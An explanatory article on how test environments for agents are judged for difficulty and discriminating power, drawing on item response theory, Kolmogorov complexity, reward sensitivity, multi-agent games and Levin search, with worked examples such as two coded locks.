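# Difficulty and discriminating power of the environments used to test agents

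## What an environment must do to measure an agent's ability

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a computer program, an animal or a person. An environment is the system in which the agent acts, such as a maze, a video game or a piece of software with a bug in it. Researchers test an agent by putting it in an environment, letting it act and scoring the outcome. Every agent can get out of a maze with a single corridor and none can get out of a maze without an exit, so neither maze shows which agents are better at mazes.

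An environment's difficulty is how much ability an agent needs to reach a given level of reward in it. Its discriminating power is how much scores differ between agents of different ability. Most of the tools for measuring these properties come from the older fields of psychometrics, which measures people's mental abilities, and algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that produce it.

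### The loop of observation, action and reward

The environment presents an observation, the agent responds with an action, and the environment returns a reward (a number, higher when the agent does better) and the next observation. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give the example of a chimpanzee in front of three buttons and three cells, one of which holds a ball. If the chimpanzee presses the button for that cell, it gets a banana, which counts as a reward of 1; any other button gives a reward of 0. The ball then appears in a random cell for the next round.

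The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from the whole history of observations, actions and rewards so far. A policy can therefore include learning, such as trying each button in turn and staying with whatever worked. An episode is one run of the loop from a start to a stopping point, and the total reward is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Some researchers take the average instead, or give less weight to late rewards. In an episode of 30 rounds, a chimpanzee that always matches button to ball collects 30 bananas, while one that always presses the leftmost button or presses at random collects about 10.

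*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same vocabulary for agents built on language models. An action is text or a call to a software tool, an observation may be a web page or the output of a program, and the reward may depend on whether the answer is correct. The agent has far more actions to choose from than three buttons, but the loop of action, observation and reward is the same.

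In the chimpanzee's game, the same presses can earn different numbers of bananas because the ball moves at random. Suppose the ball instead moves from the left cell to the middle, then to the right, then back to the left. The environment is now deterministic, so the same start and the same actions always produce the same observations and rewards. This makes scoring simpler, since one run of a policy that makes no random choices gives its exact total reward. But a chimpanzee that has memorised "left, middle, right" can now collect every banana without watching the ball.

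A test usually uses many environments, drawn from a set called its environment class. Shared rules or restrictions define the class, which might be all mazes of a certain size or all games that a certain description language can express. The class determines which abilities the test measures. For example, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point to environments in which actions affect the rewards but never the observations, so they require prediction but no planning. The chimpanzee's game belongs to that class because no button moves the ball.

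### Four agents in four environments

Hernández-Orallo (2013) writes in *Complexity distribution of agent policies* that people usually, and informally, associate difficulty with the expected result over a set of agents, and discriminating power with the variability of the results. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, suggest the variance as a simple measure of this variability. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

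Take four agents whose order of ability is already known, and let them loose in four environments where scores run from 0 to 1.

| Environment | Agent 1 (weakest) | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 (strongest) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giveaway | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Staircase | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reversed staircase | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

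By mean score, Giveaway is easy and Wall is hard, but neither distinguishes between agents. Real tests contain many such items. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports on a test of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, of which 143 were answered correctly by all twelve language models and 5 by none. Those 148 questions, more than a third of the test, don't help compare any two of the models.

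A row of equal scores in the table can have several causes. Giveaway might return the same reward whatever the agent does, in which case it could never separate any agents. Or it might only be too easy for these four, and a much weaker agent might fail in it. Wall might be too hard for them or it might be broken, so low scores alone are poor evidence of difficulty. *MMGist* (2026) reports that, in a set of 23,250 questions about images, all twelve models tested got the same 695 wrong. A manual check found that 27.8% of those 695 were defective, with faults that included wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording.

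The two staircases have the same mean and variance, but Reversed staircase ranks the agents backwards, so you can't tell from those two numbers alone which is the better test. Some real games have a similar fault. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks*, analysed the results of about 40 learning programs on Atari video games and found that 4 of the 41 games they could analyse tended to favour the weaker programs. One was Tennis, where a program that never serves avoids losing many points, which may be why better players scored lower.

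So spread is not enough, and the scores must also rise with ability. The correlation between score and rank in the table shows whether they do. It is 0.99 for Staircase and −0.99 for Reversed staircase. In real tests the true ranking is unknown, so the tester needs a substitute. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses the score on the rest of the test. For 66 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, one question had a correlation of 0.84 with the rest, while others had correlations near zero or negative. The method works as long as most of the test is sound. If all but one of the environments were reversed staircases, the one good environment would appear to be faulty.

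There are also environments where agents' results vary a lot but no ranking exists. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe a competitive game in which one agent outperforms a second, the second outperforms a third, and the third outperforms the first, as in rock, paper, scissors.

### The logistic curve

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychometrics, places test-takers and test items on one scale, working from the record of who solved what. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies it to coding agents, with the agents as test-takers and the tasks as exam problems. A common version describes each item by a curve:

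p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the probability that an agent solves the item, and θ (theta) is the agent's ability. The other three letters describe the item. The chance level c is the success rate of agents with hardly any ability, about 0.25 for a question with four options. The difficulty b is the ability at which p is halfway between c and 1. The discrimination parameter a sets how steeply p rises with ability at that point, where the slope is a(1 − c)/4.

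Hernández-Orallo plots the curve for a = 1.5, b = 3 and c = 0.1. An agent of ability 0 succeeds with probability 0.11, barely above chance, and an agent of ability 3 with probability 0.55. The probability climbs from 0.26 to 0.84 between abilities 2 and 4, but gains only about 0.03 between 5 and 6. The item is therefore informative only about agents whose ability is near its difficulty. Four agents with abilities from 6 to 9 would each succeed at least 99% of the time, and their results would look like a row for Giveaway. The variance thus depends on which agents take the test, whereas the discrimination parameter a is a property of the curve. The sign of a also shows whether success rises or falls with ability, which the variance does not. When a is negative, the curve falls as ability rises, and the item behaves like Reversed staircase.

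The Rasch model is a simpler version that sets c to 0 and gives every item the same a, so items differ only in difficulty. *CWE-bench* (2026) applies it to current agents on 250 software security tasks. For the task of median difficulty, the Rasch model predicts success rates of 77% for a top tier that includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 61% for a middle tier and 42% for a lower one. If a is 1, these rates place the top tier's ability about 1.2 units above the task's difficulty, the middle tier's about 0.4 above and the lower tier's about 0.3 below.

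Whether the simplification is harmless depends on the data. On eight benchmarks (fixed collections of test items) that count a safe response as a correct answer, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that the discrimination parameter *a* varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, so the assumption that it is equal across items failed on all eight. Adding a chance level, *c*, improved the fit on only one of them, by a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo likewise leave *c* out for video games, reasoning that random play scores poorly there.

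### Kolmogorov complexity

All of these numbers are limited because they come from agents' results. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, objects that item response theory cannot be used to predict the difficulty of an item that nobody has solved yet. Ten unsolved items all have the same record, even if one will be solved next month and another in twenty years. Some researchers have therefore looked for a measure of difficulty that does not depend on agents' results, usually starting from Kolmogorov complexity.

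The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million 1s in a row have low complexity because a short program can print 1 a million times. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because it has no pattern that would allow a program much shorter than the record itself.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because a program in one language can run in another through an interpreter whose length does not depend on the object. The constant hardly matters for long objects but can make up most of the total for short ones. No procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity exactly for every object. Any program that prints the object gives an upper limit, but a shorter one may exist, so researchers can only approximate the true value from above. A popular substitute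 is Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length and is computable.

An early experiment with letter series makes it plausible that a complexity measure such as Kt is related to difficulty. The C-test, from 1998, asks for the next letter in series of known Kt. At a Kt of 9 bits, a series might run a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. At 14 bits, it might run c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, and the answer, d, takes most people longer to find. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report that people's results on the test correlated highly with their results on a conventional IQ test. But a letter series does not react to what the test-taker does, and it is less clear how the complexity of an environment's program relates to the difficulty of acting in that environment.

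### Two locks

Two imaginary locks show how different ideas of difficulty can conflict. In each round, the agent takes 20 actions, each a 0 or a 1. The reward is 1 if the actions match the lock's code and 0 otherwise, and then the lock resets. The agent gets no hints during the round. Both locks are deterministic, since the codes never change and the same 20 actions always earn the same reward. Lock A's code is twenty 1s, while Lock B's has no pattern, like a record of twenty coin tosses.

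Exactly one of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences opens each lock, so an agent that acts at random has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance per round of opening each one. After 1,048,576 rounds, it has only a 63% chance of having succeeded at least once. Judged by random play, the locks are equally difficult.

Agents with a little more structure do better on lock A than on lock B. The policy "always press 1" opens lock A in every round and lock B in none. An agent that tries the simplest codes first opens lock A within a few rounds, but it has to work through the list to open lock B, which takes about half a million rounds on average. A test of 1,000 rounds on lock A would therefore separate agents that look for simple codes from agents that act blindly, while on lock B nearly all of them would score zero.

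Kolmogorov complexity ranks the locks in the same order, because a short program can produce lock A's code, but no program much shorter than the code itself can produce lock B's. This ranking needs some caution at 20 digits, where the choice of programming language can affect program length more than the difference between the codes does. If both codes had 20,000 digits, the shortest program for lock A would hardly grow, the one for lock B would grow by nearly 20,000 bits, and changing the language could do little to close the gap.

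## When an environment can tell agents apart

One way to build a test is to generate environments from random programs and run agents in them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe warn that many of these environments would be useless. Some return the same observation and reward forever, and short programs produce many of these. Others return observations and rewards that look random, such as successive digits of π. An environment may also start well but contain a dead end, after which the rewards no longer depend on what the agent does. All agents that reach the same dead end collect the same rewards from there on, so the tester learns nothing from the rest of the episode.

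### Reward-sensitive environments

To keep such environments out of a test, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require that actions matter at every point. They call a deterministic environment n-actions reward-sensitive if it passes this check:

1. Take any sequence of actions from the start, of any length. Because the environment is deterministic, these actions fix everything that has happened so far.
2. Look for two ways to continue that have the same number of actions, m, where m is at least 1 and at most n.
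3. Add up all the rewards for each of the two complete sequences. The totals must differ.

The check has to succeed for every sequence in step 1, including sequences that no sensible agent would play. The two continuations must have equal lengths. Otherwise, an environment that gives a reward of 1 after every action would pass, because six actions earn more than five. Both totals include the same rewards from before the split, so the difference must come from the last m actions. The best and worst totals that the agent can still reach in m actions must therefore differ for some m ≤ n.

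The chimpanzee's game meets the condition with n = 1 when the ball moves in a fixed order, because only one button earns a banana at each point. A larger n makes the condition easier to meet.

One small environment that fails to tell agents apart has two actions, 0 and 1. The agent's first action takes it into one of two rooms, where it stays.

| Place | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 1 after the repair |
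|---|---|---|---|
| Start | reward 0, go to room A | reward 0, go to room B | reward 0, go to room B |
| Room A | reward 0 | reward 1 | reward 1 |
| Room B | reward 0 | reward 0 | reward 0.1 |

In the environment's decision tree, every reward in the branch that begins with action 1 is zero. An agent in room B can't get to room A, and the environment fails for every n. Giving a reward of 0.1 for action 1 in room B fixes this. The agent still can't get to room A, but its actions in room B now affect its reward. The repaired environment passes with n = 2. It fails with n = 1 because the first action earns nothing either way, so a difference can only appear at the second action.

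Under the definition, any difference between the totals counts, however small. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention that a tester could set a minimum difference, such as the gap between the highest and lowest possible single reward. That gap is 1 here, and the repaired environment would then need n = 10, because an agent in room B has to take action 1 ten times to earn a total of 1.

### Environments with chance

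Hernández-Orallo and Dowe assume determinism for simplicity. When chance affects the rewards, two continuations can have different totals through luck alone, so a lottery that ignores the agent's actions would pass the check. Comparing expected totals, which are averages over the possible chance outcomes, avoids this problem. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give the example of choosing between a fair die and a loaded one. Suppose the reward is the number rolled, and the loaded die shows a six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time. The expected reward is 3.5 for the fair die and 4.5 for the loaded one, so the choice matters. If both dice were fair, the expected reward would be 3.5 whichever one the agent chose.

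In the chimpanzee's original game, the ball moves at random, so every list of buttons chosen in advance has the same expected reward. If the check used only past actions, the game would fail it, even though an agent can get more reward by watching the ball. The comparison therefore has to start from everything the agent has seen, including where the ball is now. With the ball in the left cell, the left button has an expected reward of 1 and the other buttons 0.

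### Second chances

Another way to deal with dead ends is to let the agent undo every mistake. In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, an environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any situation to any other. (The word has a different meaning in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), which is about whether the average reward over many runs equals the average along a single endless run.) An ergodic environment has no dead ends unless the whole environment is one, as when the agent can move freely between rooms that all give the same reward. The repaired environment above is not ergodic because no action leads out of either room.

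Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reject ergodicity as too restrictive, because many real environments give no second chance. They expect agents that always have one to become greedier and less reflective, and they think ergodic environments are easier to learn and succeed in. A test of only ergodic environments could not show whether an agent thinks before it acts irreversibly. A reward-sensitive environment can include irreversible mistakes, as long as the agent's later actions still affect its reward.

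Even so, many board games fail the condition. In English draughts (checkers), there are positions where every move loses against a good enough opponent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest changing the scoring so that, for example, losing in 45 moves is better than losing in 25. But this also changes the goal of the game. A player in a lost position may have to choose between dragging the game out and setting a trap that loses quickly if the opponent sees it, and the new scoring favours dragging it out.

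Draughts can still distinguish between players even if nothing matters after the decisive mistake, because better players reach lost positions less often. The two-room environment can also separate agents before its repair. In an episode of 100 actions, an agent that enters room A and always takes action 1 from then on earns 99, while any agent that enters room B earns 0. A deterministic environment can separate agents only if at least two sequences of actions from the start lead to different totals. Requiring the same at every later point saves testing time, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe this restriction as "simply a practical thing".

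### A reward-sensitive lock that separates almost nobody

Reward sensitivity is not enough for discriminating power either. The lock from the previous section gives a reward of 1 for the right 20 actions and then resets. The worst moment for an agent is just after a wrong first action, when the other 19 actions in that round can't earn anything. The 20 actions of the next round can, so two continuations of 39 actions can have different totals. The lock is therefore reward-sensitive with n = 39, whatever its code.

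Suppose that 100 agents press at random for 1,000 rounds each. Most likely they all score 0. If an agent that already knows the code joins them, it scores 1,000. The scores go from all equal to as far apart as possible, although the environment and its n stay the same. Reward sensitivity depends only on the environment, while discriminating power also depends on which agents the tester compares. The definition requires that a better sequence of actions exist, but possibly none of the agents can find it.

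The same gap affects environments whose rewards look random. If the rewards don't depend on the actions, the environment fails the check, as it should. But if the rewards depend on all the past actions through a scrambling formula, the environment would normally pass, and agents that can't work out the formula would get different scores by luck. The result of the check also doesn't depend on which agents score higher, so an environment that ranks agents backwards can pass.

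Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prefer a small n, because a large one allows environments that give no reward for thousands of actions. For a test of limited length, they recommend that n be no larger than the number of actions in the test, and they consider it a good choice to make the two equal. Insa Cabrera (2010), in *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes*, defines a test so that they are equal. With the lock, this gives a test of 39 actions, which is one too few for a second attempt. An agent whose first action is wrong then cannot earn any reward in the remaining 38. Setting n equal to the number of actions guarantees only that actions matter at the start of the test, so a smaller n is safer.

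### Fine and coarse discriminating power

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define discriminating power by comparing the scores of actual agents. They work with environments that hold several agents at once, such as games and team sports. The tester puts the agent under test into one role and fills the other roles with opponents and team-mates, who make up the line-up. To compare two agents, the tester gives each of them the same role in the same line-ups. There are two ways to turn the scores into one number:

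- Fine discriminating power: take the difference between the two agents' scores in each line-up, then average these differences over the line-ups.
- Coarse discriminating power: average each agent's scores over the line-ups, then take the difference between the two averages.

For a larger group of agents, both measures average over all pairs, and also over the roles if the game has more than one.

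The tester has to choose what counts as a difference. One option is the squared difference, which relates the measure to the variance. If an environment has no other agents, there are no line-ups to average over, so fine and coarse power are the same. For N equally weighted agents, both then equal the variance times 2N/(N − 1). The four agents in Staircase, whose scores have a variance of 0.1, give 0.27. Another option is to count 1 if the scores differ at all and 0 if they are equal, as Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo do when they analyse particular games. Staircase then gets the maximum of 1, but so would an environment with scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53.

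Fine and coarse power can differ widely, as they do in matching pennies. In this game, two players each show a coin as heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and otherwise the second player wins. The reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose the tester compares two simple agents as first player against two equally common opponents.

| First player | Against "always heads" | Against "always tails" | Average |
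|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always tails | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The two agents score differently against each opponent, so fine discriminating power is 1 if any difference counts as 1. Their averages are equal, so coarse discriminating power is 0. With absolute or squared differences, coarse power cannot exceed fine power, because averaging first lets differences cancel out. But if any difference counts as 1, coarse power can be higher. For example, when two agents score differently against only one of 100 equally common opponents, fine power is 0.01, but coarse power is 1 because their averages differ slightly.

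Coarse power is the relevant measure for a test that reports one average score per agent. When fine power is high and coarse power is low, the agents do well against different opponents, a difference that a single average doesn't show. Both measures, like the variance, are unaffected by which agent scored higher.

### What opponents and team-mates change

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo prove that the choice of opponent can determine whether matching pennies tells agents apart. If the only opponent always shows heads, "always heads" and "always tails" get opposite results and fine power is 1. If the opponent shows heads or tails at random, every agent wins half the time on average, and fine power is 0 for any group of agents. In terms of expected rewards, the whole game is then a dead end, although the rules are the same.

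They also examined the prisoner's dilemma, a predator-prey game, Pac-Man and robot soccer, partly by proof and partly by estimate. In all five games, fine power can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on which agents the tester compares and who else is playing. A figure for Pac-Man's discriminating power therefore means little without a description of the ghosts and the players under test. If the ghosts cooperate well enough, they catch every player early, and the game can't tell good players from bad ones. In the predator-prey game, three predators have six moves to catch one prey on a 4-by-4 grid. Predators that coordinate well always succeed, so the game can't separate predators above that level.

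Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define a team as a set of agents that always receive the same reward, which makes team-mates harder to tell apart. In robot soccer, all five players on a team share one score. To learn about one of them, the tester has to replace that player and keep the other nine, which is how fine discriminating power works. The replacement may turn a defeat into a win, or change nothing because the rest of the team is too strong or too weak for one player to matter. Team-mates also can't be ranked by their rewards in a shared game. Three of the six pairs of roles in the predator-prey game consist of two predators, so at most half of the comparisons there can produce a strict ranking.

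Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest starting a test with opponents and team-mates that are not too clever, then replacing them with agents closer in level to the one being tested as its level becomes clearer.

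## Whether difficulty lies in the environment, the actions or the policy

In a reward-sensitive environment, an agent can always still do better or worse, but the definition doesn't specify how hard it is to do better. To quantify this, a tester first has to decide whose complexity to measure. This choice didn't arise for the letter series of the C-test, where the problem and its solution are equally complex. The rule "move forward three letters" generates a, d, g, j, and it is also what the test-taker has to find. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, argues that the difficulty of a series came from the complexity of its solution. In an environment, the complexity of the problem and that of the solution can differ. A huge maze with a patternless layout takes many bits to describe, but if the exit is at the end of the first corridor, "walk straight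 on" solves it.

### K(μ), h and ħ

Hernández-Orallo defines three measures for a deterministic environment μ (mu) and an episode of t actions. In all of them, K is Kolmogorov complexity.

- For the environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes everything the agent faces: the possible states, the rules for moving between them, the observations, the rewards and any other agents.
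- For the actions, h(μ) = min K(α), where α ranges over the action sequences of length t that earn the highest possible total reward.
- For the policy, ħ(μ) = min K(π), where π ranges over the policies that earn the highest possible total reward. The symbol ħ reads "h-bar".

The last two take a minimum because an environment can have several best solutions, and the agent needs only the simplest.

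Hernández-Orallo proves that neither h nor ħ can exceed K(μ) by much:

h(μ) ≤ K(μ) + K(t) + c and ħ(μ) ≤ K(μ) + K(t) + c

Here c is a constant that depends on neither the environment nor t. The proof for h describes a program that prints a best action sequence:

1. The program contains the shortest description of the environment, which takes K(μ) bits, and the shortest description of t, which takes K(t) bits.
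2. It simulates the environment on every possible sequence of t actions and adds up the rewards. The number of sequences is finite, and in a deterministic environment each has a single total.
3. It prints the first sequence with the highest total.

The instructions for steps 2 and 3 are the same for every environment, so they add only a constant. The shortest program for a best sequence cannot be longer than this one, which gives the bound. For ħ, a policy can contain the same program, run it before the first action and then play the sequence it outputs. K(t) is usually small, since about 15 bits can encode an episode length of 20,000.

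An environment with a short description therefore always has a short best policy, but the reverse does not hold. For example, lock A's code is twenty 1s. Adding a screen that shows a fixed, patternless list of 20,000 digits unrelated to the code raises K(μ) by about 20,000 bits, but "always press 1" still opens the lock.

The bound is also too loose for comparing environments, and Hernández-Orallo calls bounds of this kind "useless in practice". Hernández-Orallo's experiments use a family of 256 small environments. A program for any of them takes at least a few thousand bits, but the programs have nearly all of those bits in common, and the rules that distinguish the environments account for at most 8 bits.

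### Long descriptions of easy environments

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment that behaves without any pattern for 1,000 cycles and then repeats those cycles forever. K(μ) is high because the description has to include all 1,000 cycles. Suppose that each cycle has one right action out of two, worth a reward of 1. A perfect score requires the right actions from the start, so h and ħ are also about 1,000 bits. But a short policy can press 0 for the first 1,000 cycles, remember which presses earned a reward, and play the right actions from then on. Over 100,000 cycles, it loses only about 500 rewards and so earns 99.5% of the maximum.

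Complexity can also be too rare to matter. In another of their environments, the observation and the reward are constant except on cycles whose number is a power of 2, when they depend on a complicated formula over the agent's past actions. Only 10 of the first 1,000 cycles are powers of 2, so an agent that never works out the formula can lose little reward.

An environment's complexity can also lie where agents rarely reach it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe imagine an environment with two actions that is simple everywhere except in one region, which the agent can enter only by taking one particular sequence of n actions out of the 2^n possible. The region makes K(μ) high, but an agent that acts at random misses it with probability (2^n − 1)/2^n. With n = 20, all but one in 1,048,576 such agents would find the environment very simple. Whether ħ is high depends on where the rewards are. If the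 region holds the highest rewards, the best policy has to deal with it, even though hardly any agent will discover those rewards. If the highest rewards are elsewhere, ħ can be low.

In these cases h and ħ go together. Hernández-Orallo separates them with an environment whose observations are incompressible and which rewards the agent for repeating each observation as its action. The chimpanzee's game becomes such an environment if the ball follows a fixed, patternless list of 1,000 positions. Each position is one of three and takes about 1.58 bits, so K(μ) and h are both at least about 1,580 bits. The policy "press the button for the cell with the ball" is still as short as before.

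So h is the right measure only for an open-loop policy, which plays a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what it observes. A chimpanzee playing with its eyes shut would need the whole list of actions, and a longer list for a longer game, whereas the policy of watching the ball stays the same length. Hernández-Orallo prefers ħ for both reasons, and also because a tester wants to know about agents, and two agents of very different complexity can produce the same actions.

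### Short rules and costly play

Chess is a problem for all three measures. Its rules are short, so if the opponent also has a short program, K(μ) is low and, by the bound, so is ħ. A short program can choose the best move by searching every continuation to the end of the game, but no computer could finish the search. The proof of the bound also requires an impractical amount of computation, since step 2 simulates 2^t sequences even when there are only two actions. Hernández-Orallo accepts this and notes that the bound would fail for a measure that counts time, such as Levin's Kt. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had earlier written that an environment with low K will look simple. Chess seems to contradict that, unless "simple" means only that the best play has a short description.

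Counting the environment's computation time does not help to measure difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed a version of Kt that adds the logarithm of the environment's slowest response time to the length of its program. But a program that applies the rules of chess and moves for a simple opponent responds almost at once, while the player has to do much more computation.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about agents in general. Predicting what an action will do can take extensive computation, even in an environment with a short description. The paper defines "work-bounded complexity" as the length of the shortest extra input that an agent needs to reach a required performance within a given computation budget. In chess, a player with an unlimited budget would need little beyond the rules, but one with a few seconds per move would need a lot of stored knowledge about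 openings, endgames and how to judge a position.

### The two locks

The two locks differ only in their codes. Suppose that in some programming language, describing a lock's mechanism takes 1,000 bits, and describing its code takes another 5 bits for lock A and 20 for lock B. Suppose also that the policy "always press 1" takes 5 bits, and that a policy that repeats a given 20-digit code takes 5 bits plus the bits for the code.

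| Environment | K(μ) | ħ(μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Lock A | 1,005 | 5 |
| Lock A with the screen of 20,000 digits | about 21,000 | 5 |
| Lock B | 1,020 | 25 |

K(μ) ranks the two plain locks correctly, but the difference is only 1.5% of the total, and the irrelevant screen reverses the order. The screen does not affect ħ. Nothing the agent observes helps it open either lock, so h ranks the locks in the same order as ħ but adds the bits for the length of the episode.

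### Almost the best policy

The definition of ħ covers only policies with the highest possible reward, but a slightly worse policy may be far simpler. Hernández-Orallo illustrates this with an invented environment in which the best policy has a complexity of 30 and policies with a complexity of 14 do almost as well.

A change to lock B has a similar effect. Suppose the lock clicks after every correct digit, whatever the agent pressed before. A policy can then press 0 twenty times, note where the lock clicked, and press 1 in all the other places from the next round on. This policy scores 999 in a test of 1,000 rounds without containing the code. A score of 1,000 still requires the code from the start, so ħ stays at about 25 bits, although the clicking lock is easier than the silent one.

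Hernández-Orallo's remedy is a tolerance, ε (epsilon). With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, a policy is acceptable if its expected reward is at least 1 − ε, and the difficulty of an environment is the length of its shortest acceptable policy. With a tolerance of 0.001, the difficulty of the clicking lock no longer depends on how complex the code is. The drawback is that an environment's difficulty is defined only relative to a chosen standard. But that seems right for a game like Pac-Man, where it makes little sense to ask how hard the game is without specifying a target score.

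With this definition, an 80-bit policy can't be acceptable in an environment with a difficulty above 80, because the difficulty would then be 80 at most. An environment has the lowest possible difficulty if every policy succeeds in it, and infinite difficulty if none does. A maze without an exit, for example, has infinite difficulty, so a tester can discard it.

A single shortest policy is still a fragile basis for a measurement, so Hernández-Orallo also gives a version that takes every acceptable policy into account:

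difficulty = −½ log₂ Σ 2^(−2L(π))

L(π) is the length of policy π in bits, and the sum runs over the acceptable policies. A single acceptable policy of 10 bits gives a difficulty of 10, and adding a second of the same length lowers it to 9.5. Short policies dominate the sum, so the difficulty is never far below half the length of the shortest one.

### Search effort

A tolerance does not account for running time. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) discusses a task given to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals: choose the panel with fewer dots. The dots vary in size, so the darker panel does not always have more of them. A program can still do well without counting by picking random points on each panel, checking how many fall on a dot, and choosing the panel with the smaller share.

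| Random points per panel | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.575 |
| 10 | 0.746 |
| 50 | 0.850 |
| 100 | 0.868 |

Many of the animal studies count 80% correct as success. By that standard, 50 points are enough and 10 are not. Under a measure based on program length alone, a million points would do just as well, since the program hardly gets longer.

In *Stochastic Tasks* (2015), Hernández-Orallo measures difficulty by the computation needed to find an acceptable policy using Levin's universal search, which runs programs in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of length L up to i bits for 2^(i − L) steps, so a program gets half as many steps for each extra bit of length and twice as many in each new phase. The search stops when it finds an acceptable policy.

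The cost of this search is easy to bound. The programs are in a code in which none is the beginning of another, and for such a code the values of 2^(−L) add up to at most 1. Phase i therefore takes at most 2^i steps in total, and all the phases up to i together take fewer than 2^(i + 1). A policy that has L bits and needs S steps gets enough time once 2^(i − L) reaches S, which happens when i reaches L + log₂ S. So the search takes roughly 2^L × S steps, and the logarithm of that number is the difficulty:

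Kt(μ) = min [L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ)]

The minimum is over the acceptable policies. Suppose a policy for either lock needs 20 steps to play one round. Lock A's 5-bit policy succeeds in phase 10, after fewer than 2,048 steps of search. Lock B's 25-bit policy does not succeed until phase 30, by which time the search may have taken two billion steps. The locks' difficulties are about 9.3 and 29.3. Each extra unit of difficulty doubles the work, so lock B takes about a million times as much work as lock A.

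*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) notes that this search makes Kt computable. Every phase of the search ends, whereas nobody can tell in general whether a program without a step limit will finish. The search can still take a lot of computation, as lock B shows, and it never ends if no acceptable policy exists.

One drawback is that a policy's length no longer limits the difficulty of the environments in which it can be acceptable, unless the test limits the number of steps. An 80-bit policy may now be acceptable in an environment with a difficulty of 200 if it takes an astronomical number of steps there.

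### Tasks with chance

When chance affects the results, a single run can make a bad policy look good or a good one look bad, so the search needs several trials to identify a good policy.

Hernández-Orallo still has a good reason to include chance. If a task always asks for 1252 divided by 626, the shortest policy is "answer 2", which is also the shortest policy for 6 divided by 3, so its length has nothing to do with division. A policy that can divide takes more bits, and the extra bits are justified only when the numbers vary from trial to trial.

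The extended measure adds a term for checking:

difficulty = min [L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ) + log₂ B(π, μ)]

B is the number of trials that it takes to be confident that the policy is acceptable:

B = z² × Var / (R − T)²

R is the policy's average reward, Var is the variance of its rewards, and T is the acceptance threshold, which is the best achievable average minus the tolerance. z sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. Checking takes longer when the rewards vary a lot or their average is close to the threshold.

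Suppose that a policy of 10 bits takes 200 steps per trial, each trial is a win (1) or a loss (0), and the threshold is 0.5. If the policy wins 80% of the time, about 7 trials are enough, and the difficulty is about 20. At 60%, it takes 92 trials and the difficulty is 24. At 51%, it takes 9,600 trials and the difficulty is 31. The formula is approximate because it assumes that trials are independent and equally long and that their average is normally distributed. Hernández-Orallo also starts every check with two invented results, a 0 and a 1, so that a chance run of similar results in the first few trials doesn't end the check too early.

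### What the agent brings with it

Agents that remember earlier trials complicate the measure, because a policy can then itself be a search. For lock B, the policy "try every code in turn and stay with the one that works" is short. Over 100 million rounds it loses at most 1,048,575, about 1%, so it is acceptable with a tolerance of 0.02. The search also adds almost nothing to the average number of steps per round, so lock B would look nearly as easy as lock A. Hernández-Orallo recognises that the initial effort has too little weight when there are very many trials, and that policies that spend time exploring are at a disadvantage when there are very few. In the extended measure, the number of trials comes from the check itself, which avoids an arbitrary choice, but difficulty still depends on that number.

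Real agents also don't search as Levin's method does, because they usually modify a policy that has worked fairly well instead of trying the next program in the list. Hernández-Orallo considers building such shortcuts into the measure, but there are infinitely many of them, and the result would depend on how the agent represents its policies. Levin's search at least favours none of them. It also fairly represents what an agent without prior knowledge can do with a silent lock, where a nearly correct code earns nothing, but it will tend to overstate the work needed when rewards guide the agent towards a good policy.

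The dependence on a programming language also remains, since a language with a one-symbol instruction for lock B's code would make lock B the easier of the two. This matters for trained agents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) studies the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on a task, and proves that access to a trained model can only reduce this length. Without the model, the length is at most the length with the model plus the bits needed to encode the model. Translating from English to Spanish, for example, needs a very long policy from scratch, but perhaps only one sentence of instructions for a language model.

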